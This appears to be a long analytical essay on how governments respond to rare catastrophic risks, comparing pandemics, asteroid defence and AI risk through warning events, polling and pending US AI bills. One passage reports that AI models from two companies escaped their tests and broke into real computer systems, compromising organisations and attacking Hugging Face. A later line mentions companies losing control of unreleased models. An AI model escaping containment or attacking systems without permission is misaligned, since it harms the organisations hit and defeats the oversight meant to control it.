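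A month after the discovery, the agriculture department required farmers to test milking cows before moving them to another state. It did not order nationwide testing of milk until December 2024, by which time the virus had reached more than 700 herds in 15 states. Farmers had little reason to look for the virus, because a positive test could stop them from moving cattle, and most infected cows recovered. Responsibility was again divided between agencies, with state and federal agriculture officials controlling access to the farms and health officials responsible for the workers.

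By early 2025 the CDC had counted 70 human infections since the start of 2024, 41 of them in people exposed to dairy cattle, and one death. The true number of infections was higher. When researchers tested the blood of 115 dairy workers in Michigan and Colorado, eight had antibodies from a recent infection, and only four of them remembered being ill.

Some preparations for influenza worked well. State laboratories could already test for H5 viruses, and the government quickly ordered 4.8 million doses of vaccine. It never offered them to farm workers, whereas Finland began vaccinating people at risk in 2024. In May 2025 the health department cancelled awards to Moderna worth about $766 million, mainly for developing an mRNA vaccine against bird flu. The CDC ended its emergency response in July, after several months without a new human case.

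A limited response was defensible, since most patients had mild illness and the virus did not spread between people. The slow testing is harder to defend, because officials needed tests to know whether the danger was still low.

### Ebola in Ituri

The Bundibugyo epidemic was a harder test. On 5 May 2026 WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, in DR Congo's Ituri province, where four health workers had died within four days. A laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus on 15 May. Reuters (2026) reported that WHO described a "critical four-week detection gap" between the first known patient's symptoms and the laboratory result. It also reported that WHO said on 20 May that the outbreak had probably begun two months earlier.

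WHO's Director-General declared a PHEIC two days after the laboratory result, without first convening the usual committee of experts. Titanji says no PHEIC had been declared that way before. By 5 June, WHO and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, had published a response plan costing $518 million.

Even so, Ebola cases in DR Congo rose from about 500 to more than 12,000 in under six months. The counts below come from WHO, except those for 9 August, from *Ebola Virus Disease in the Era of One Health and Global Preparedness*, and 24 November, from Xinhua's *Ebola cases surpass 12,000 in DR Congo as outbreak remains acute* (2026).

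| Date (2026) | Confirmed cases in DR Congo | Deaths | New cases per week since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June | 515 | 91 | – |
| 9 August | 4,381 | 2,011 | 423 |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 | 582 |
| 6 October | 8,728 | 4,205 | 501 |
| 24 November | 12,021 | 5,904 | 470 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | 463 |

Based on the weekly figures, the epidemic seems to have stopped accelerating around the end of August, but it had slowed only a little by December. Controlling it kept getting more expensive. The plan for November 2026 to May 2027 costs $1.58 billion, three times as much as the first plan and more than the Pandemic Fund has awarded in total.

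Contact tracing was missing most new patients. Health workers list everyone a patient may have infected and check on them for 21 days. WHO reports that they were reaching 79 to 84 percent of listed contacts each week, not far below the 95 percent target. But only about 11 percent of new patients had a link to a known contact, according to Xinhua's *Ebola cases top 11,000 at 6-month mark, challenges remain* (2026). Many families also avoided treatment centres or could not reach them. Of 372 deaths reported in late September and early October, 264 happened outside the centres.

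Other African countries did much better. Uganda had 20 confirmed cases and ended its outbreak by the end of August. Kenya had nine cases, the first confirmed in early October, and had found no new ones since 19 October. Nigeria traced 62 contacts and expected to declare its outbreak over on 7 December. These countries had an easier task because they knew which virus to look for and were not fighting a war in the affected area. Still, their success suggests that some of the capacity built since the West African epidemic had lasted.

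Scientists had also had 19 years to develop a vaccine since discovering the Bundibugyo species in 2007. A US patent covers the virus from that year's outbreak, but nobody paid to turn this knowledge into a product.

### Did the aid cuts delay detection?

Critics of the Trump administration blamed its aid cuts for the late detection, but there were other causes. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 45* explains that the test responders normally use in Ebola outbreaks cannot detect Bundibugyo. Samples had to travel more than 600 miles to Kinshasa, and cancelled flights disrupted transport. Fighting had displaced many people in the region.

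The cuts may have made the transport problem worse. WMRA (2026), an American public radio station, reports that USAID had supported a much closer laboratory in Goma and helped fly samples out of remote parts of Ituri. But the rebel group M23 had captured Goma in January 2025, so American money might not have kept that route open. American officials, who would normally have known sooner, heard about the outbreak only on 14 May, the day before the official declaration.

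Mirugwe thinks the loss of American programmes probably contributed, but calls the evidence circumstantial because nobody has published a list of which activities in the affected area stopped. He also concludes that the delay in detecting Bundibugyo in 2026 was well outside the historical range, but his own figures don't support this. The median time to detection for outbreaks in WHO's African region from 2017 to 2019 was eight days, but a quarter of them took 28 days or longer, at a time when USAID was fully funded.

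WHO has since set a goal of detecting new threats within 24 hours. In Ituri, a better field test and a reliable way to move samples would probably help meet that goal more than any change in who pays.

### Why attention and money declined

The ordinary fading of attention explains the polls best. Americans stopped treating COVID-19 as a priority between 2021 and 2023, before the big aid cuts and while the disease was becoming less dangerous. Fatigue probably contributed, as it did in Finnish newsrooms, but polls can't show whether people are tired of a subject or have good reason to worry less.

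Neither explanation fits mpox, where rich countries' attention depended as much on who was at risk as on the virus. They had never paid much attention to it where it was most common, and it had circulated in Africa for more than 50 years before the first mpox emergency in 2022. Rich countries then vaccinated their own people, but DR Congo, where the disease was centred, still had no vaccine when a new variant led to the second emergency in August 2024. Cullinan (2026), in *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’*, reports this history as given by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, a group that has pressed for reform since COVID-19.

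A backlash against pandemic restrictions also had direct effects, and it came from people who remembered COVID-19 well but had drawn a different lesson from it. By September 2021 at least 26 American states had passed laws limiting the powers of public health officials. When the United States rejected the amended health regulations in 2025, Kennedy said they would open the door to the propaganda and censorship he associated with COVID-19. Trump's order to leave WHO cited its handling of the pandemic.

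Budget pressure mattered more in Europe. In February 2025 Britain announced that it would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027 to pay for defence, and France and Germany also cut their aid. Cullinan (2026), in *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens*, likewise suggests that other global crises had reduced leaders' interest in pandemics.

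Deliberate American policy accounts for most of the sudden drop in health aid. Total aid fell by about $10.5 billion between 2024 and 2025, and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation attributes more than $9 billion of that to the United States. A gradual loss of interest would not explain why 83 percent of an agency's programmes ended within weeks, though it may have made the cuts politically safer, because few voters were still thinking about pandemics. A different election result might have produced a much slower decline, so the fall in aid is weak evidence that panic always turns into neglect by itself.

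### Preparedness as biodefence

With aid budgets shrinking, health officials and drug company executives on a panel at the World Health Summit in Berlin in October 2026 urged governments to treat pandemic preparedness as "biodefence" and fund it as a core part of national security instead of an optional health expense. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge*, reports that the drug industry's international federation co-hosted the panel. The federation's members would sell many of the products that governments would buy under such a policy.

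The main attraction of treating pandemic preparedness as part of defence is money. In June 2025 NATO members agreed to raise defence-related spending to 5 percent of national income by 2035, including up to 1.5 percent for things like protecting infrastructure and making civilian services more resilient. For a country with a national income of $2 trillion, 1.5 percent is $30 billion a year. Spending one-hundredth of that on preparedness would provide $300 million, nearly as much as the Pandemic Fund has awarded in an average year.

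Defence ministries are used to paying for things they hope never to use. Governments keep their air forces in peacetime, but health departments have often lost funding after a few years without a major outbreak. Much of what defence ministries bought would also help against natural outbreaks, as Morse argued in 2003.

But American biodefence after 2001 also left a national stockpile suited to anthrax and smallpox, and a security budget might again favour threats from enemies. Governments may also keep their findings about dangerous viruses secret, which would make the PABS negotiations even harder.

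Biodefence would probably do least to prevent outbreaks at their source. A defence ministry can buy vaccines and air filters, but it has no obvious reason to pay for less crowded poultry farms or for vets in another country's villages. Its duty is to protect its own population, so it may well prefer a stockpile at home to a laboratory in Ituri, even if the laboratory would prevent more deaths. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chairs the Independent Panel, wants governments to invest instead in local clinics and in communities that can report unusual illness early. That would help people who are ill now and catch outbreaks sooner, but it is much harder to present as defence.

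Governments could pay for prevention as well as biodefence products, since the cheaper prevention measures would cost only about $2.2 billion a year worldwide. Unless they set aside money for prevention, a biodefence budget will probably go to products that companies already sell.

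## Asteroids, AI and other dangers with few precedents

Pandemics are rare, but they have happened often enough for people to estimate their frequency and study how governments responded. Some other dangers have hardly any past disasters to learn from. Nobody in recorded history has seen an asteroid a kilometre wide hit the Earth, and no artificial intelligence (AI) system has caused a catastrophe. Governments have dealt with the risk from large asteroids fairly well even without a disaster to prompt them.

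### Why the search for asteroids lasted

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid impact had killed off the dinosaurs. Astronomers began to ask how many large objects still cross the Earth's path, but governments funded few searches. In 1992 a workshop organised by NASA, the US space agency, proposed a network of search telescopes, but the network was not funded.

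In July 1994 about 20 pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter over six days. Astronomers had predicted the collision more than a year earlier, so they were watching through telescopes all over the world. Some impacts left dark marks about as wide as the Earth. That month a committee of the US House of Representatives asked NASA for a plan to find most of the large asteroids near the Earth. In 1998 NASA adopted a ten-year goal of finding 90 percent of those at least a kilometre wide.

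The comet was probably not the only reason, since four years passed before NASA adopted the goal. In March 1998 an astronomer announced that an asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, and others ruled this out within about a day. Hollywood also released two films about impacts that year. But the search continued for years afterwards, and in 2011 NASA announced that astronomers had found more than 90 percent of the kilometre-wide asteroids, about three years after the deadline. None was on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

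In 2005 Congress set the harder goal of finding 90 percent of the asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020. It did not provide enough money at first, and by 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half. NASA's inspector general reported that the agency's budget for this work rose from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014. Part of that increase came after an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in February 2013, injuring some 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass.

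In September 2022 NASA tested whether it could deflect an asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a body about 160 metres wide that circles a larger asteroid and posed no danger to the Earth. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds in the time Dimorphos took to complete an orbit, which was almost 12 hours. The impact shortened that time by about 33 minutes.

It helped that astronomers can count asteroids. Only about a thousand near the Earth are a kilometre wide or more, and once astronomers have measured an orbit well, they can usually predict it for about a century. If they find 90 percent of these asteroids and none of those is on course to hit, the risk from that size falls to about a tenth of what it was, as long as the missing ones are no more dangerous than average. People who catalogue animal viruses cannot reduce the risk in this way, because they cannot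 tell which virus will cause a pandemic.

The search was also cheap and had few opponents, since nobody's income depended on leaving asteroids untracked and astronomers welcomed the work. Deflecting asteroids was more controversial. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

Asteroids are good evidence that governments can act on a danger before it has killed many people, but weak evidence that they act on the largest dangers. In *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), the US National Research Council estimated that asteroids would kill an average of 91 people a year over the long run, after allowing for the large ones already found. Fan and colleagues estimated that pandemic influenza kills 720,000 a year, almost 8,000 times as many. Governments nevertheless made more progress on asteroids,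 which were easier to deal with.

### Warning events

A warning event, which writers on AI often call a warning shot, is a limited harm or visible failure that shows a larger danger is possible. It can be a near miss that hurts nobody, and it becomes a focusing event only if it draws wide and sudden attention. The comet that hit Jupiter was a warning event for the Earth. The accident at Three Mile Island was also a warning event, and it led to stricter rules even though the nuclear industry had powerful commercial backers.

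The response to a warning event can last and still be too small. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Within a year they set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Both measures stayed in place for decades, but by 1986 the number of nuclear warheads in the world had more than doubled.

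Many people hope that a warning event will lead governments to deal with the risk of an AI catastrophe. This hope depends on four claims:

1. A limited AI failure will happen early enough to leave time to act.
2. People will recognise it as a sign of a larger danger.
3. They will broadly agree on what it means.
4. Governments will then do enough, and the measures will last.

Even if each of the four claims is likely, it may not be likely that all of them are true. As an illustration, if each had an 80 percent chance of being true given that the ones before it were, the chance that all four were true would be about 41 percent (0.8^4). Governments could also act without a warning event.

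In 2020 AI safety researchers debated whether COVID-19 was a test of these claims. The pessimists pointed out that most governments failed to prepare even though they had earlier outbreaks to learn from, repeated warnings from scientists and several weeks' notice. They argued that if institutions do no better with AI, gradual progress may not be much safer than a sudden leap.

### Would the warning come in time?

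Some pandemics come without warning. SARS appeared 17 years before COVID-19, which left plenty of time to prepare, but HIV was spreading between continents before doctors knew it existed.

Warning signs of danger from AI are more likely if it improves gradually. By one definition of gradual progress, the world economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. People would then have years of experience with powerful but less dangerous systems, and could learn from those systems' failures.

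Some failures of this kind have already happened. According to PBS, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in the summer of 2026 that some of their models had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems without permission. Newton (2026) reports in *The AI safety vibe shift* that Anthropic's models compromised at least three organisations and that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody can know yet whether these events came early enough.

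A warning event is also less useful if the next danger behaves differently. Isolating patients stopped SARS because people were most infectious when they were already ill, but people spread COVID-19 before they felt sick. Some of the optimists in 2020 expected warnings from AI to be more useful, because they thought stronger systems would misbehave for much the same reasons as weaker ones. They may be right, and researchers can run thousands of experiments on an AI system, which they can't do with a virus that has not emerged. But SARS and COVID-19 differed in only a few features, and the measures that worked in 2003 still failed to stop COVID-19.

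### Would people recognise it?

In March 2020 some commentators were still dismissing COVID-19 as no worse than influenza. Dismissing the danger seemed more sensible than calling for early action, which looked like panic. Most Western governments had at least a month to buy masks and expand testing, but did not use it.

The optimists replied that governments did react within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for an epidemic. If infections double every four days, one case becomes about 33,000 after 60 days, or 15 doublings. A two-month delay would matter much less if governments had several years to respond to AI, but people may take longer to act when no crisis forces them to decide.

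Recognising an AI failure depends partly on whether the company responsible reports it. An AI company may be as reluctant to report trouble as American dairy farmers were to test their cows for H5N1. In a September 2026 letter to the US Senate, campaigners for stricter rules complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). In the best-known cases that summer, though, the companies announced the failures themselves and paused some of their tests.

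### Would people agree and act?

People drew opposite lessons from SARS and from COVID-19. Taiwan built a command centre after SARS, while Britain seems to have concluded that such diseases were easy to contain. Americans split along party lines over how dangerous COVID-19 was, even as it killed hundreds of thousands of them. One pessimist in 2020 predicted that AI risk would become partisan too.

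Governments can sometimes act without agreement. The United States tightened its rules on dangerous virus experiments in 2024 and 2025, although its intelligence agencies still disagreed about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

Lasting action is harder to get. None of the laws Congress passed early in the COVID-19 pandemic was aimed at preventing another one, and the White House preparedness office that Congress created later had almost no staff within three years. Taiwan kept its command centre, so a warning event can have lasting effects, but that event had killed dozens of people in Taiwan.

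COVID-19 may also make governments look worse than they were. They did reduce deaths, first through lockdowns and then with vaccines. In 2020, one researcher raised the argument, in reply, that anyone who takes the pandemic as a guide should therefore expect a partly successful response to AI, with some serious harm but not extinction. The researcher did not find this convincing. Partial success is worth much less if a single failure could be irreversible.

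The optimists' best argument was that people decide whether to build and release an AI system, whereas nobody decides whether a new virus will evolve. A government could therefore stop a dangerous system before it was built. This is an advantage, but if several companies have similar technology and one refuses to slow down, caution by the others may not be enough, just as a virus can still spread to a country with good laboratories from a neighbour without any.

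### How AI differs from pandemics and asteroids

| | Large asteroids | Pandemics | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past disasters | None in recorded history, but craters from earlier ones | Several per century | None |
| How people estimate the chance | By counting asteroids and craters | From the frequency of past pandemics | From experiments, theory and judgement |
| Who would lose from strict precautions | Hardly anyone | Farmers, animal traders, taxpayers | AI companies, their investors and many users |
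| Who gives the warnings | Astronomers | Scientists and health agencies | Researchers, campaigners and the developers |

The lack of past disasters makes it hard to say how much effort AI risk deserves. Marani and colleagues could estimate the chance of a severe pandemic from four centuries of epidemics, but there is no similar record for AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems behave as intended) at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Spread evenly over the decade, 10 percent is about 1 percent a year, or 82 million expected deaths a year in a population of 8.2 billion. That is more than 100 times the figure for pandemic influenza.

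The expected loss from AI can be large even if Hubinger's estimate is far too high. Expected deaths from AI would equal those from pandemic influenza if the yearly chance of extinction were about 1 in 11,000. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would still rate influenza as much more dangerous. The calculation doesn't show which estimate is right or whether any particular measure would help. Years without a disaster are also weak evidence of safety when AI systems keep becoming more powerful.

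Wiener's argument about the rarest catastrophes applies here, since people have no experience of an AI catastrophe to learn from. But unlike asteroids, AI is something people encounter regularly. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that roughly a quarter of American adults use chatbots every day. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share using AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14 percent in April 2025 to 21 percent that November, and the share who never used it fell from 51 to 38 percent. Regular users may notice failures sooner. They may also conclude that a tool they use to write emails can't be dangerous, or object to rules that would make the tool worse.

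Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the AI company Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, almost 60 times what the Pandemic Fund has awarded since it began. The sale set a record even though the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group, had published a statement warning about the company's risk-taking the day before. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed the statement.

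In Downs's model, attention fades when people learn that a solution would require them to give up something they value. The search for asteroids never had this problem, but a long pause in AI development would face it at least as much as a ban on the wildlife trade. Inspections or better monitoring inside AI companies would require users to give up much less, so these measures have better prospects under Downs's model.

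### When the developers give the warnings

Leading AI companies warn about their own products, whereas people who sell wild animals do not usually warn the public that their trade could cause a pandemic. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "serious" risks, and several industry leaders called for slower development, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026).

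These warnings are hard to interpret. The developers know more than outsiders about unreleased systems, and calling for rules that would slow their own work seems to go against their interests. But calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings can double as marketing. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thinks people can also reasonably suspect the companies of shifting blame or trying to shape regulation in their favour, but that the warnings still deserve to be taken seriously.

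Jacob Coxon's warning is harder to explain as marketing. Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest. Giving up that money suggests he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about the danger.

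### The surge of September 2026

In 2023, AI experts and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which called for treating the danger as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By 2026, governments were spending so little on pandemics that giving AI the same priority would have meant doing less than the signatories probably intended.

Coxon's resignation got far more attention than earlier warnings. His post had 159 million views within days, and Hubinger's reply agreeing with him had 41 million. These figures overstate the number of people reached, because some saw the posts many times. But *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also describes a surge in public attention to AI risk, which company chiefs then increased by calling for a slowdown.

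Several researchers had already resigned from AI companies with similar warnings (Fortune, 2026), and Hubinger had been saying such things in public since at least 2022. This time, unusually, current employees publicly agreed. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face and AI's mathematical breakthroughs had made the public more receptive by September. This is plausible, and alarm about Zika spread in a similar way after journalists linked the virus to brain damage in babies. But Lambert wrote during the surge, and almost any event of the previous year could seem to have prepared the public for it.

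The surge had little visible effect on what Americans thought about the speed of AI development, because most were already worried.

| Poll (2026) | AI is moving too fast | About right | Too slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | – | 2% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The February figures come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), the May figures from YouGov (2026) and the September figures from Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The questions differed, and 16 percent of people in the Pew survey said they were not sure, so the polls can't rule out a small change. But they show no sign of a jump like the one in concern about the coronavirus in the spring of 2020. People may have thought about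 AI more often in September without changing their minds about it.

The polls hint at a growing party division. In a YouGov poll at the end of May, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. In the September poll, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), the figures were 76 and 54 percent, a gap of 22 points. Different pollsters asked the two questions, so some of the widening may not be real. President Trump had opposed slowing AI development because he feared that China would gain an advantage, and his supporters may have followed him.

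Large majorities in both parties still wanted the government to keep AI under human control. About eight in ten adults called this extremely or very important. About as many wanted protection for workers, so the poll does not show that fear of extinction was their main concern. Trust in politicians was low, with 39 percent saying neither party could do a good job on AI.

### From attention to law

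By mid-September 2026, committees of the US House of Representatives had approved 11 AI bills since the start of the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The White House set up a group called the Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). It gave the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

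By early December, three bills had become the main proposals for regulating AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require tests of advanced AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model.
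- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

These bills focus much more on prevention than the laws Congress passed during COVID-19. Legislators had more freedom to focus on it because they did not also have to pay for hospitals and unemployment benefits. But none had become law, and only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican supporter. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will have to start again in the next Congress.

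Even if Congress passes the SAFE AI Act, public attention may fade before it takes effect. Most parts of the act would take 18 months to come into force, so if it became law in mid-2027, they would begin around the end of 2028, more than two years after Coxon resigned. Most Americans stopped treating COVID-19 as a top priority within about two years. A law can stay in force after public attention fades, but Congress would also have to keep funding the evaluators, and such funding can easily shrink, as it did for the preparedness grants.

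### Does one worry push out another?

Some critics of extinction warnings think such warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination and false information. Psychologists call the general idea the "finite pool of worry". If people can worry only so much, more fear of one danger should mean less fear of others.

COVID-19 was a good test of whether a new fear reduces concern about other dangers, because it frightened so many people so quickly. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents considered climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19. Surveying the same people twice gives stronger evidence than two separate polls,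 though the study covers only one country and the first months of the pandemic.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, found that when people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change but did not worry about it less. The shift in attention fits what happened in Finland, where the invasion of Ukraine pushed COVID-19 out of the news. People can fear two things at once, but front pages have limited space and legislatures have limited time.

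Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint about AI in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. Whichever headlines they saw, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

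Participants in the experiments read only a few headlines, which is very different from living through months of coverage, and the experiments could not test which topics editors or legislators would drop. A Senate committee that spends months on extinction risk may have no time left for discrimination by AI systems, even if every senator cares about both. There is also little sign that AI has made people worry less about disease. In Pew's international surveys, concern about infectious disease hardly changed between 2022 and 2025, although AI became far more prominent.
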